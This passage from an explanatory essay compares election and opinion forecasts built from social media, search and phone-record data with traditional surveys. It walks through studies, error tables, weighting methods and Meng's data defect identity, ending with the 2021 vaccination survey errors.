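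To judge the estimates of vote share, Gayo-Avello compared them with a baseline that assumes every party repeats its previous result.

| Election | Baseline MAE (points) | Mention counts | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president 2008, by state | 5.9 | 15.9 | 13.1 |
| Germany 2009 | 3.8 | 1.7 | – |
| US races 2010 | 8.9 | 17.1 | 7.6 |
| Ireland 2011 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 3.7 (with polls) |
| Singapore 2011 | 3.4 | 5.2 | – |
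| Dutch Senate 2011 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.0 (with polls) |
| France, presidential run-off 2012 | 4.7 | – | 3.3 |
| France, legislative 2012 | 4.7 | – | 2.4 |

Mention counts beat the baseline in three elections out of six, including the German one. The failure in Singapore matters because the country bans polls before elections. Forecasters there had no polls to use instead of traces, but the mention count was still less accurate than the previous election result. Sentiment analysis, in which software labels posts as favourable or hostile, beat the baseline in five elections out of six. However, two of those five forecasts also used polls, and the baseline is undemanding. Where Gayo-Avello could compare the estimates with pre-election polls, the polls were usually closer to the result.

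None of these studies was a real forecast, and Gayo-Avello's conditions for one are demanding but ordinary. The forecaster should fix the rules for collecting and counting posts in advance, publish the forecast before the election, and report its error beside that of a reasonable baseline. The method should also account for how users differ from voters, including the fact that only some users post about politics, and for spam and organised propaganda. Only two of the studies he reviewed had tried to correct for who the users were. In his view, a forecaster who thinks such corrections are unnecessary can still meet the standard by showing that the uncorrected method works in several elections with different kinds of bias.

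The broadest later review is Skoric, Liu and Jaidka (2020), *Electoral and Public Opinion Forecasts with Social Media Data*, which pools 74 published studies. Their vote-share forecasts were off by an average of 4.8 points, roughly twice the error Puleston found for a single late poll. Accuracy varied widely with the method.

| What the forecast used | Average MAE (points) | Number of estimates |
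|---|---|---|
| Sentiment from word lists | 6.4 | 30 |
| Counts and network features | 5.0 | 103 |
| Word lists plus counts and network features | 4.8 | 5 |
| Sentiment from machine learning | 3.6 | 74 |
| Machine learning plus counts and network features | 2.1 | 20 |

Network features describe who follows, mentions or retweets whom. Machine-learning sentiment analysis learns from labelled examples instead of using a fixed list of words.

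The 2.1 in the last row equals the long-run polling average, but it rests on only 20 estimates. Skoric and colleagues label its spread, 0.94, a standard deviation, but across the methods the reported spreads shrink as the number of estimates grows, as standard errors do. If 0.94 is a standard error, the 95 percent range is about 0.3 to 4.0 points, which includes the 3.6 for machine learning alone. The true range is probably wider, because several estimates can come from the same study and share its chance errors.

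The ranking also depends on the measure of accuracy. Machine-learning sentiment had a much smaller average error than word lists but a lower R-squared, 0.41 against 0.69. Some of the estimates in the table were also scored against polls, not votes. Reproducing a poll at lower cost can be useful, but it can't show that polls are unnecessary.

### Choosing the evidence after the result

These averages probably overstate how well traces predict outcomes, because most of the studies were done after the result was known, when researchers could choose a measure that matched it. In the British general election of 2015, different measures put different parties ahead. According to a New Statesman (2015) article promoting an election app, the Conservatives led on Facebook with 514,000 likes, ahead of the anti-EU party UKIP with 477,000 and Labour with 329,000. On Twitter, UKIP was the most mentioned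 party, with 945,000 tweets, but Labour's Ed Miliband was the most mentioned politician.

After the Conservatives won, an analyst could choose Facebook likes and report that social media had predicted the result, but a forecaster before the vote had three signals pointing to three different parties and no tested rule for choosing among them. The likes were not a free expression of support either, since the Conservatives were reportedly spending more than £100,000 a month on Facebook. *Using social media to predict the general election?* (2015), an academic chapter, describes its own selection of online data as cherry-picked and fitted in retrospect.

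Less obvious choices, such as the collection period, have the same effect. Jungherr and colleagues tried five collection periods for the German election of 2009 and got errors between 1.5 and 3.3 points, with an average of 2.2. A researcher who tried all five and reported only the best would show an error about a third below the average without having improved the method. This can happen without any intent to cheat if a researcher who already knows what a sensible answer is keeps adjusting the dates or keywords until the result looks sensible.

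Selective publication leaves whole studies out of the literature. Suppose ten teams use the same method in ten elections and miss by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 points. The method's average error is 5.5 points. If only the teams that missed by less than 5 points publish, even a review that correctly averages the published results will report 2.5. The literature on digital traces includes some failures, so the real distortion is smaller than in this example, but nobody knows by how much.

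Polls are less exposed to this problem. Pollsters also judge how to weight responses and who is likely to vote, and they can hold back a poll that looks odd, but they publish their numbers before the result is known and cannot withdraw them afterwards.

### Forecasts published before the vote

The fairest comparison uses forecasts made from trace data and published before election day. Few exist, and the British ones had mixed results. In 2010 Tweetminster, a service that followed British politics on Twitter, projected the parties' vote shares from mentions of their candidates. According to Research Live's *Tweetminster buzzing over election prediction*, the projection's average error was 1.75 points, about the same as three established pollsters and better than YouGov. Like the pollsters, Tweetminster overestimated the Liberal Democrats.

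Five years later a more sophisticated attempt failed. Its method came from *Predicting elections for multiple countries using Twitter and polls*, a study of the 2014 European elections by Tsakalidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues. They considered earlier work with Twitter alone ineffective. Each day their model used the number of users who mentioned a party, the number who expressed a negative opinion of it, and the party's share in the polls.

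The team then tested the model on the Greek election of January 2015. In a University of Warwick press release, *Computer scientists use Twitter to predict UK general election result* (2015), the team reported that the model beat all 31 of the latest polls and three exit polls, but did not mention whether the Greek forecast was published before the vote. Beating 31 polls in the same election is also less impressive than beating one poll in each of 31 elections, because polls in one election tend to err in the same direction, so a forecast that leans the other way can beat them all at once.

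A team using tweets to forecast the British election issued a press release on 7 May 2015, the day of the vote, and expected to do better than the polls again. New Statesman reported that its forecast gave Labour 34 percent and the Conservatives 33. The Conservatives won 37.8 percent and led Labour by more than 6 points, a result outside the forecast's stated range of uncertainty. The final polls had made almost the same error, so the tweets did not correct it.

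Burnap, Gibson and colleagues had published another forecast the day before, in *140 Characters to Victory?* (2015), based on 13.9 million tweets. They deliberately followed three of Gayo-Avello's conditions but did not correct for who uses Twitter. They expected Labour to be the largest party in a hung parliament, but the Conservatives won an outright majority. The polls also pointed to a hung parliament, so the 2015 election does not show that surveys forecast better. It does show that trace data missed the same result as the polls in an election where an independent source would have been most valuable.

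Google Trends is a public index of how often people search for a term. Three days before Victoria's state election on 28 November 2026, its data suggested that people in the state were searching more for the Liberal leader, Jess Wilson, than for any other party leader, according to the Gippsland Times' *Search interest in Victorian party leaders* (2026). Wilson's Liberal-National Coalition won, ending 12 years of Labor government, as Xinhua reported in *Opposition coalition wins state election in Australia's Victoria* (2026).

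The search ranking pointed to the right winner, but the polls already did. Sondagio's *Victorian election results 2026* (2026), from a site that averages polls, had the Coalition ahead of Labor by 57.4 to 42.6 percent after minor parties' votes were redistributed. The polls also estimated each party's share of the vote, which a ranking of leaders cannot do.

The polls were most useful for One Nation, a right-wing populist party that had won 0.3 percent in 2022. The final polls put it at 21.8 percent, and it had 20.1 percent in the provisional count. The polls missed by 1.7 points, while assuming a repeat of 2022 would have missed by almost 20. Trace forecasters hope to have an advantage with new parties, but their most embarrassing failure is the German Pirate Party, whereas the polls measured One Nation well even though it was nearly a newcomer.

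With 57.5 percent of the vote counted, Sondagio's *How our polls and forecast did* (2026) put the polls' average miss at 2.2 points for the four main parties, close to the historical norm. But the polling average underestimated the Coalition by 3.4 points and overestimated Labor by 3.2, an error of 6.6 points on the gap between them.

Turning votes into seats added more error. The site expected the Coalition to win about 49 of the 88 seats. The day after the vote, Sondagio's count had the Coalition ahead in 66, while *Vic election front of mind for Google Trend searches* (Durkin, 2026) gave it 58. Before the campaign began in earnest, *Victorian Election is ‘too close to call’ today* (Roy Morgan, 2026) had projected 46 seats for Labor and the Greens and 42 for the Coalition and One Nation. That projection combined polling with estimates of which voters each party could still persuade, so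 the polls alone may not explain the error.

Search activity can peak too late to help with forecasting. Durkin reports that the largest rise in election searches, more than 4,000 percent, came as people checked the results.

### Whether better language models could close the gap

Supporters of replacing surveys can answer that most of this record comes from crude software. Gayo-Avello partly agreed. He called the use of sentiment analysis in these studies naive and expected better methods to improve predictions. The later averages support him, since the typical error fell from 6.4 points with word lists to 3.6 with machine learning. Current language models handle sarcasm, nicknames and context far better than either, so a forecaster using them should misread fewer posts.

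There is still just indirect evidence that using language models to interpret what people write would make digital traces as accurate as polls. The largest recent study, by Li and colleagues (2026), fitted its model to a result that was already known and used the news outlets people shared, so it doesn't test how much interpreting their words better would help. A convincing test would use a language model to forecast several elections in advance and compare its errors with those of polls from the same week.

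Better software for interpreting posts can also reduce error only so far, and TwitVote gives a rough idea of the limit. Its users stated their votes outright, so software had nothing to interpret. Nearly 86 percent had voted for Obama, who won about 53 percent nationally. A model that classified every post correctly would still have overestimated his share by 33 points. TwitVote's volunteers were probably more lopsided than Twitter users as a whole, but the *Literary Digest*'s 1936 ballots were just as easy to read, and they missed the result by 19 points.

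Language models might also reduce this second kind of error by estimating users' age, sex, location and past vote from their posts. Gayo-Avello found the ages of about 2,500 people, and a model could make such estimates for millions. The forecaster would then weight the users to match the electorate, as pollsters do. But that requires reliable figures for the electorate, which come from censuses, official results and surveys.

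## The case for combining traces with surveys

Supporters of combining the two kinds of evidence use surveys to establish the level of an outcome, such as a candidate's support, and traces to fill the gaps between surveys in time and place. The gaps exist because pollsters can't afford to survey every state every day.

Suppose a state poll puts a candidate at 48 percent on 1 October, and no other poll appears for three weeks. In earlier polls, the candidate gained 1 point for every 5-point rise in the favourable share of tweets. If that share rises 10 points by 10 October, the forecaster estimates support at 50 percent. This estimate takes its starting point and conversion rate from the polls and the change since 1 October from the tweets.

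### The procedure

Most studies of this kind follow roughly the same steps.

1. Collect a benchmark survey that measures the outcome for some people, places or dates.
2. Match each survey result with traces from the same people, places or dates, and fit a model that predicts the result from features of the traces, such as word counts or calling patterns.
3. Apply the model where traces exist but surveys don't.
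4. Test the model on survey results held out of the fitting, and compare its errors with those of a baseline such as the latest poll in the same state.
5. Run new surveys and refit the model.

Refitting is necessary because people keep changing how they use a platform. Diaz, Gamon and colleagues (*Online and Social Media Data As an Imperfect Continuous Panel Survey*, 2016) studied all Twitter activity during the 2012 US campaign, along with the search histories of a large panel of web users. The mix of people taking part shifted from day to day and even hour to hour, especially around major events. A conversion rate estimated in a quiet week may therefore fail in the week of a debate, when a forecaster most wants a fresh estimate. Researchers later repaired a failed flu model in a similar way, and some have proposed combining AI companies' telemetry with surveys.

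### State polls and the words in tweets

*Predicting and Interpolating State‐Level Polls Using Twitter Textual Data* (Beauchamp, 2017) used more than 100 million political tweets, located by state, as the trace data and 1,200 state polls from the 2012 presidential campaign as the benchmark. *Want the most telling presidential polling data?* (O'Connell, 2016) reports that the tweets came from 24 states and ran from 1 September to election day.

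The model learned which of thousands of words became more or less common as a state's polls moved, so the polls determined how much weight the model gave each word. To limit overfitting, Beauchamp used regularization, which penalizes a model for relying on many words and so removes most of the uninformative ones.

*Predicting, Extrapolating and Interpolating State-level Polls using Twitter* (Beauchamp, 2014), an earlier version of the work, tested the model at successive points in the campaign, always predicting polls later than those used to fit it. The tweets predicted short-term changes better than past polls alone, which are a fair baseline because a forecaster without Twitter would have had them. As O'Connell reports, the model worked especially well during and just after the presidential debates, and it followed a surge towards Mitt Romney and then away from him.

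O'Connell adds that the model picked the winner in all but two states. This is less impressive because only Indiana and North Carolina changed sides between 2008 and 2012, so assuming that every state would repeat its 2008 result would also have missed no more than two. The evidence for the method is that it predicted daily movements in other polls, rather than votes.

### Phone records and wealth in Rwanda

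Diaz and colleagues recommend using traces mainly where surveys cost too much to run. Poor countries are an obvious case. Angola, for example, held no census between 1970 and 2014.

Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On (2015), in *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata*, obtained the call and text records of Rwanda's largest mobile network. They phoned a random sample of 856 subscribers, asked them roughly 75 questions on topics such as housing and possessions, and got permission to link the answers to each person's records. They built a single index of wealth from the answers.

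Software then turned the phone records into several thousand measures of how much, when and with whom people communicated, and where they travelled. As with the tweets, the model kept only the measures that helped to predict the survey answers. The University of Washington's information school gives the example of "flashing", in which a poorer person rings a wealthier friend and hangs up at once so the friend will call back and pay (UW iSchool, 2016).

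For people held out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and reported wealth was 0.68. This is an R-squared of about 0.46, so more than half of the variation between individuals remained unexplained. Blumenstock and colleagues then applied the model to the other 1.5 million subscribers, averaged the predictions by district, and compared them with a government survey of 12,792 households. The correlation was about 0.92 across Rwanda's 30 districts and 0.79 across 492 village-sized areas.

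Districts are easier to predict than individuals because averaging thousands of predictions cancels most of the random error. Some of the correlation reflects the large gap between urban and rural areas, which can be predicted without phone records, but the correlation persisted within each type of area. The model can also produce estimates for groups of 5 to 15 subscribers, but no other data exist to check them.

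A harder test is whether the phone records improve on the information a government already has. Estimates from Rwanda's 2009 phone records matched the 2010 distribution of wealth more closely than the previous household survey, from 2007, did, so an official looking for the poorest districts would have done better using the phone estimates. The phone survey cost $12,000 and took four weeks, compared with more than $1 million and 12 to 18 months for a typical national household survey. The $12,000 doesn't include a price for the call records, which the researchers got from the operator.

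In the Rwandan study, Blumenstock and colleagues surveyed a random sample of the subscribers whose records they analysed, and they could match each person's answers to that person's calls. Studies of Twitter lack this advantage.

### Weighting a skewed sample

Forecasters who can't interview a random sample of a platform's users can weight the users they have. Suppose men make up 93 percent of a sample but 47 percent of the electorate, and a candidate has the support of 45 percent of men and 55 percent of women. The raw estimate is 0.93 × 45 + 0.07 × 55, or 45.7 percent. Weighting men and women by their shares of the electorate gives 0.47 × 45 + 0.53 × 55, or 50.3 percent.

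The general formula, called poststratification, divides the population into cells such as "women over 65 in Ohio":

estimate = Σ (N × y) / Σ N

Here N is the number of people in a cell, y is the estimated support in that cell, and the sums run over all cells. The correction works if the people sampled in each cell resemble the rest of that cell. Smaller cells make that more plausible, but they contain fewer sampled people to estimate y from.

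The figures for men in the example come from *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015), which reports on a daily poll offered to Xbox users for the last 45 days of the 2012 US campaign. The poll collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. The sample was mostly men, and 65 percent of it was aged 18 to 29, compared with 19 percent of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Romney, but Obama won the election.

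Wang and colleagues divided the electorate into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. This left about two respondents per cell, too few for a simple average. They therefore used multilevel regression, which estimates a cell with few respondents partly from similar cells. The estimate for older women in Ohio, for example, draws on responses from older women elsewhere and from other people in Ohio. The researchers took the size of each cell from the 2008 exit polls rather than the 2012 ones, so that the method could be used during a live campaign.

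On the day before the election, the weighted estimate of Barack Obama's national share was off by 0.6 percentage points. The average error across the states and Washington, D.C., was 2.5 points. Even for women 65 and over, who were rare on Xbox, the estimate was within a point of the 2012 exit poll. Konitzer, Corbett-Davies and Rothschild later reported that a single non-representative poll from 2016, adjusted in a similar way, was at least as accurate as averages of traditional polls.

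These results show that weighting can correct for a badly skewed sample, but the Xbox data were survey answers, not traces. The players reported whom they supported, along with their age, party and previous vote, information that does not come with a search or a tweet.

The same technique can also produce strong forecasts from surveys without tweets. *Predicting 2016 State Presidential Election Results with a National Tracking Poll* (Kiewiet de Jonge and Langer 2017) combined an ordinary national poll with census figures and each state's past results. Its estimates, published after the election, had the right winner in 50 of 51 contests, compared with 45 for assuming a repeat of 2012. A forecaster can therefore estimate results in states without polls and without trace data, so tweets are worth adding only if they improve those estimates.

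### Twitter polls and guessed traits

Twitter users can attach a poll to a post and let anyone vote in it. In *Analyzing and Estimating Support for U.S. Presidential Candidates in Twitter Polls*, Scarano, Vasudevan and colleagues (2024) collected 1,753 such polls from the 2016 and 2020 presidential campaigns, with about a million votes in total. Respondents answer a set question, so software doesn't have to interpret their words, but nobody chose the respondents and their votes are anonymous.

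In both 2016 and 2020, the typical poll gave Donald Trump about 60 percent, although he won less than 49 percent of the two-party vote. The 15 percent of 2020 polls with the most votes were further off, typically giving him 86 percent.

To weight the polls, the researchers had to guess who had voted in them. They used the accounts that retweeted or liked each poll as stand-ins for its voters. Software estimated age and sex from names, profiles and photographs, and political leaning from the accounts each user followed. A human checker agreed with these estimates 88 to 93 percent of the time, but the checker had seen the software's answers first, which probably raised the agreement.

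Scarano and colleagues then fitted a regression relating Trump's share in each poll to the make-up of its likely voters. To estimate his share of the actual vote, they put the electorate's make-up into the regression. The estimates missed the results by 0.9 points in 2016 and 1.9 in 2020. When the researchers varied the minimum number of votes for including a poll, the error stayed between about 1 and 4 points until fewer than 100 polls remained, then rose sharply.

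The method was much less accurate for separate groups of voters, such as women or people under 30, with an average error of 8 to 10 points. Errors in different groups must have partly cancelled in the total, and they may not cancel in another election. The researchers also took the electorate's make-up from exit polls for the same elections, which a forecaster would not have had in time. The study was therefore not a forecast, but it is a better test than one tuned to a known result, because the researchers did not use the actual vote to fit the regression.

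The team came closer to a forecast in 2024. On election day its research group, EQUATE-ML, published *Can public support for US presidential candidates be accurately estimated* (2024). Trump had 70 to 75 percent in raw polls on X (formerly Twitter), while the corrected average stayed around 50 percent. After the vote, Grabowicz reported a final estimate of 52 to 48 for Trump in *Can election results be predicted by correcting biases in social polls*. He called it more accurate than traditional polls, because Trump had 51.7 percent of the two-party vote counted by 7 November.

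Later counting reduced Trump's share to just under 51 percent, a lead of about 1.5 points. The estimate of a 4-point lead was therefore about 2.5 points too high, almost the same error as the average national poll's 2.6 points. Matching the polls' accuracy with such a skewed source is still a considerable achievement.

In *Converting the Twitter API into an Online Panel*, Cerina and Duch (2020) paid online workers to judge Twitter users' characteristics. In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, they used a language model instead. However, better estimates of users' characteristics won't remove fake votes from Twitter polls. In *Twitter polls exhibit large pro-Trump bias*, Grabowicz told Dolan (2024) that X detects votes bought from outside sellers but leaves them in the public count.

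Knowing users' traits may not be enough either. Pasek et al. (2020), in *Who's Tweeting About the President*, compared the tone of tweets about Obama with his approval in surveys. After they adjusted for demographics, the two showed similar long-term trends but differed greatly over shorter periods and in finer detail. That is a serious problem for using tweets to estimate approval between polls. Beauchamp's better short-term results may come from using polls to weight each word instead of scoring its tone.

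### What a second source adds

Even a trace that is much less accurate than a poll can improve a forecast, depending on how their errors are related. Let the forecaster give the poll a weight of w and the trace a weight of 1 − w. If neither source is biased on average, the poll's errors have standard deviation P, the trace's have standard deviation T, and r is the correlation between them, then

combined error² = w²P² + (1 − w)²T² + 2w(1 − w)rPT

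and the weight that makes this smallest is

w = (T² − rPT) / (P² + T² − 2rPT)

A poll error of 3 points and a trace error of 6 are both realistic assumptions. *Non-Representative Surveys* cites a typical error of 2.72 points for the average of final-week polls in American presidential elections from 1936 to 2008. The review of 74 social media studies found a mean absolute error of 4.8 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 if the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero.

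| Correlation between errors | Best weight on poll | Best weight on trace | Combined error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 |

If the errors are independent, giving the poll a weight of 0.8 and the trace a weight of 0.2 reduces the error from 3 points to √(0.64 × 9 + 0.04 × 36), or about 2.7. This gain is small and depends on the weights. A simple average of the two sources would have an error of about 3.4 points, which is worse than the poll alone.

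If the poll's and the trace's errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding the trace doesn't improve the forecast. When the poll is 1 point too high, the trace is also 1 point too high on average, so it repeats the poll's error and adds noise of its own. In general, a trace helps only if the correlation is below the poll's typical error divided by the trace's, which is 3/6 here.

Traces improve a forecast more where polls are poor. If a state's only poll is a month old and its error has grown to 6 points, a trace with an equally large but independent error should get half the weight, and the combined error falls to 4.2 points. Most of the benefit should therefore come in places and weeks without a recent poll, and little of it just before a heavily polled election.

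### Inheriting the polls' errors

A trace model is hard to make independent of polls when it is trained on them. If every poll overstates a party's support by 3 points, even a model that predicts the polls perfectly will repeat that error and extend it to states that have no polls.

The model can also learn false movements. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues found that events in the 2012 campaign changed who answered polls more than they changed how people meant to vote. When a candidate had a good week, their supporters were more willing to respond. Gelman reports strong evidence of the same effect in 2016. Beauchamp's model detected a surge to Romney around the first debate of 2012, so the tweets may have correctly predicted a change in the polls that was mostly a change in who responded.

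Supporters can partly answer this objection, because a constant bias cancels out of comparisons. If polls overstate a party's support by 3 points everywhere, the model can still show where the party is stronger and whether it is gaining. To correct the estimated level of support, forecasters can use past election results. Wang and colleagues did this with the Xbox data, using the relationship between polls and results in the 2000, 2004 and 2008 elections to convert their daily estimates into forecasts of the vote. The conversion shrank large early leads, which tend to fade.

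*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) proposes a more direct correction. It measures the correlation between answering a poll and supporting a candidate in 2016, calculates how much the same correlation would distort a 2024 poll, and subtracts that amount from the poll's estimate.

This works only if the bias persists. *Post-2024 U.S. Presidential Election Analysis of Election and Poll Data* (2025) found that pollsters' bias changed in both size and direction from one election to another. If polls overstated a party by 2 points last time and understate it by 1 point this time, subtracting the old bias increases the error from 1 point to 3.

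## Who is missing from the data

A platform can record millions of people, while a typical poll questions about a thousand. According to statistical theory, this volume helps a great deal when the data cover most of the population, but when they cover less, a very slight imbalance in who takes part can cancel nearly all of the benefit. Supporters of replacing surveys hope that volume makes up for an unrepresentative sample, and defenders of surveys doubt it.

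### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, began with a practical question. Should an analyst trust a survey of 1 percent of a population, or records that cover 80 percent of it but that nobody selected at random? To compare them, Meng wrote the error of a simple average as the product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the average among people in the data minus the average in the whole population.

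The data defect correlation, ρ, is the correlation across the population between being in the data and the quantity of interest. If a candidate's supporters and opponents are equally likely to be in the data, ρ is zero. If supporters are more likely to be there, ρ is positive, and the data overstate the candidate's support.

The share of the population in the data is f. The term containing f is about 10 when the data cover 1 percent of people, 1 when they cover half, and 0 when they cover everyone.

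The standard deviation of the quantity, σ, measures how much people differ. For a yes-or-no question, it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when opinion splits evenly. If everyone agreed, it would be 0, and one respondent would be enough.

To derive the identity, let R be 1 for each person in the data and 0 for everyone else, and let G be the quantity of interest. The average of G in the data equals the population average of R × G divided by f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), which gives the formula. The derivation doesn't depend on how people entered the data, so the identity applies equally to random samples, opt-in polls and tweets. It assumes that the recorded values are correct, so it covers representation error but not measurement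 error.

Suppose 1 percent of American voters state their choice online, the two candidates are tied, and ρ is 0.005. The error is

0.005 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 points. A correlation of 0.005 sounds negligible, and the imbalance behind it is small too: about 1.05 percent of one candidate's supporters are in the data, compared with 0.95 percent of the other's.

A random sample of n people is typically off by 0.5/√n on an evenly split question, which is 2.5 points when n is 400. One percent of eligible American voters in 2016 was about 2.3 million people, so their answers would be about as accurate as those of a random sample of 400. The usual formula would give them a margin of error of 0.06 points, but the real margin is about 5 points. In a country ten times as large, 1 percent would be 23 million people, and their answers would still only match a random sample of 400, because accuracy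 depends on the share of people covered, not their number.

Random selection works so well because it keeps the correlation ρ extremely small. In a population of N people, ρ is typically about 1/√N in size, or 0.00007 for the American electorate. When people decide for themselves whether to take part, nothing keeps the correlation that small. Meng estimated a value of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's supporters in a large online election survey from 2016, so the example is realistic.

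Digital records can still be more accurate than a survey if they cover enough people. In Meng's comparison, the 1 percent survey has a response rate of 60 percent, and refusals have raised the correlation between inclusion and the outcome to five times the level expected from random sampling. Records covering 80 percent of people are more accurate than this survey if their own correlation is below about 0.0068, which is higher than any value Meng found in the 2016 data. If the records cover only half of the population, the limit falls to 0.0034, and several of the 2016 values exceed it.

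### Vaccination surveys in 2021

Researchers can rarely calculate ρ, because doing so requires knowing the true answer. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of first doses while several surveys were asking people whether they had had one. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of these surveys with the official count.

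| Survey | Typical responses | Recruitment | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations in Facebook users' news feeds | 17 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Texts and emails to sampled households with contact details on file | 14 |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by post from random addresses, with tablets for people who lacked internet access | 4.2 |

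At its worst, the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. By Meng's identity, a correlation of only about 0.01 would produce its 17-point error. The Axios-Ipsos margins of error contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, but the Census survey's almost never did.

All three were surveys with set questions and weighted answers, so the failure came from who took part and can't be attributed to trace data. The Census Bureau began with a random sample of households, but it could contact only the roughly 81 percent for which it had a phone number or email address, and most people it invited did not answer.

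Weighting did not correct the surveys' errors. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and people with no schooling beyond high school made up 21 percent of its weighted sample but 39 percent of adults. That explains part of its error, but the Census survey weighted by education and race and still overestimated vaccine uptake by more than 10 points. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, much as the Facebook survey did. Its overestimate rose to 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at the same time, so recruitment mattered more than weighting here.

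Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that the team checked missed the official figure. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a Facebook-based survey with about 25,000 responses at a time overestimated first-dose vaccination rates by 37 percentage points on average in mid-2021. A survey about a tenth of that size was still 14 points too high.

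The designers of the American Facebook survey objected in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that the data defect correlation ignores errors other than sampling bias and cannot show whether a survey is fit for tracking trends. The first point is fair, because Bradley and colleagues calculated the correlation from the total error, which would include any false claims of vaccination. But Axios-Ipsos also relied on people's own reports and came much closer, so false claims probably explain little of the gap. The second point is true in general, but these surveys got the trend wrong as well as the level, since their errors grew from a few points in January to double digits in May.

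### Who uses the platforms

Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025) surveyed 5,022 US adults by web, post and phone. The figure for X comes from PRSA's summary of the same survey, *The Most Popular Social Media Sites; a New Role for TikTok Influencers* (2026).

| Platform | Adults who use it (%) | More common among |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 84 | Younger adults, though most people of every age use it |
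| Facebook | 71 | Women and people aged 30 to 49 |
| Instagram | 50 | Women and people under 30 (80 percent, compared with 19 percent of those 65 and over) |
| TikTok | 37 | Women, people under 30, people without a degree, Democrats |
| Reddit | 26 | Men, people under 30, graduates, Democrats |
| X | 21 | Men, Republicans |

Even these figures are uncertain, because survey estimates of who uses each platform differ. Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025), conducted that September with 1,519 adults, found 38 percent using X and 46 percent using Reddit, though its figures for Facebook and TikTok were within 4 points of Pew's. Forecasters need to know who uses a platform before they can weight its users to match the population.

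A modest skew in who uses a platform can cause a large error, even in a huge dataset. According to Pew Research Center, 24 percent of Republicans and 19 percent of Democrats use X, counting people who lean towards each party. Suppose the two groups are equally large and every user posts exactly once, honestly naming their party. Republicans would write 24/43, or 55.8 percent, of the posts, which is 5.8 points above their true share. The data would cover tens of millions of people, but the error would be as large as the standard error of a random sample of about 74.

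### Who posts

Most social media users post little or nothing. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), from the UK regulator Ofcom, reports that 49 percent of British adults on social media post, share or comment, down from 61 percent in 2024. Ofcom changed its method in between and treats the trend as only indicative. People who do post vary greatly in how much they write.

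| Setting | Most active users | Share of the content |
|---|---|---|
| Political tweets by US adults (published 2022) | Top 25% | 99% |
| TikTok videos by US adults (published 2024) | Top 25% | 98% |
| Comments on Naver News, South Korea (2008–2020) | Top 10% | 50% |
| Fact-checking notes on X (published 2025) | Top 10% | 58% |

The Twitter figure comes from Pew Research Center, which also found that the typical user posted about politics three times in a year. Gutelle (2024) reports the TikTok figure, also from Pew data. The other two figures come from *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025), which analysed 260 million comments, and *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). *The Tip of the Iceberg*, a review of such studies by Oswald, Schulz and colleagues, reports that a small minority writes most political content across platforms, periods and cultures.

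The concentration of posting in a few accounts does limited harm by itself. If a tenth of a million accounts write half of the posts, and activity is even within each group, counting posts is about as precise as counting 360,000 equally active accounts, which is still far more than any poll. Concentration does more harm when heavy posters have different views from everyone else, and there is good evidence that they do. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) uses a large national election survey to show that people who feel most warmly about their own party and most coldly about the other post most about politics on both Facebook and X.

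A platform's user statistics can mislead a forecaster about who writes the posts. Younger adults are more likely to use most platforms, but Pew Research Center's *Politics on Twitter* (2022) found that people aged 50 and over wrote 78 percent of American adults' political tweets. Who posts also varies by topic. Dartmouth's *Defining Participation Bias in Social Media* (2023) describes a study in which Twitter's users were evenly split by sex and leaned Democratic, but the researchers' model estimated that men and Republicans participated more in discussions of gun control.

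Kim and Noh found that frequent commenters on Naver dominated political news more than any other subject, and popular stories more than obscure ones. They also dominated more around presidential elections than in ordinary months, which makes the problem worse for election forecasters. Some of the most active accounts are bots. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) identifies Reddit accounts that posted around 10 million comments a month.

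Likes and shares are even more concentrated than posts. *The Structure of Participation and Attention in Arabic-Language Hezbollah Discourse on X* (2026) covers one week of posts, in which 81 of the 8,148 accounts received 61.5 percent of all engagement. Total engagement on that topic would mostly measure how well those 81 accounts did that week.

### When the missing people matter less

Missing people cause no error if the forecaster isn't interested in them. A games company that wants to know how many of its current players opened the game last week has records of all of them, so f is 1 and the selection error is zero. Coverage can also be high but incomplete. Meng gives the example of American unemployment insurance records, which are excellent evidence about most workers because they cover more than 90 percent of the workforce, but which provide no evidence about federal workers because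 they leave out federal employers. The games company's records have a similar gap if it wants to forecast how many new players will join next year, because those people are not in them yet.

Unrepresentative data can also work when the goal is only to measure change, since a constant bias cancels out. But the bias can vary over time even when the pattern of participation stays the same.

Suppose vaccinated people are always twice as likely as others to answer a survey. When 5 percent of people have had the vaccine, the survey finds

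(2 × 5) / (2 × 5 + 95) = 9.5 percent

and when 60 percent have, it finds 75 percent. The error grows from 4.5 points to 15 although nobody's behaviour has changed, and the survey exaggerates the speed of the rollout. Bradley and colleagues suggest that something like this may lie behind the growing errors of 2021.

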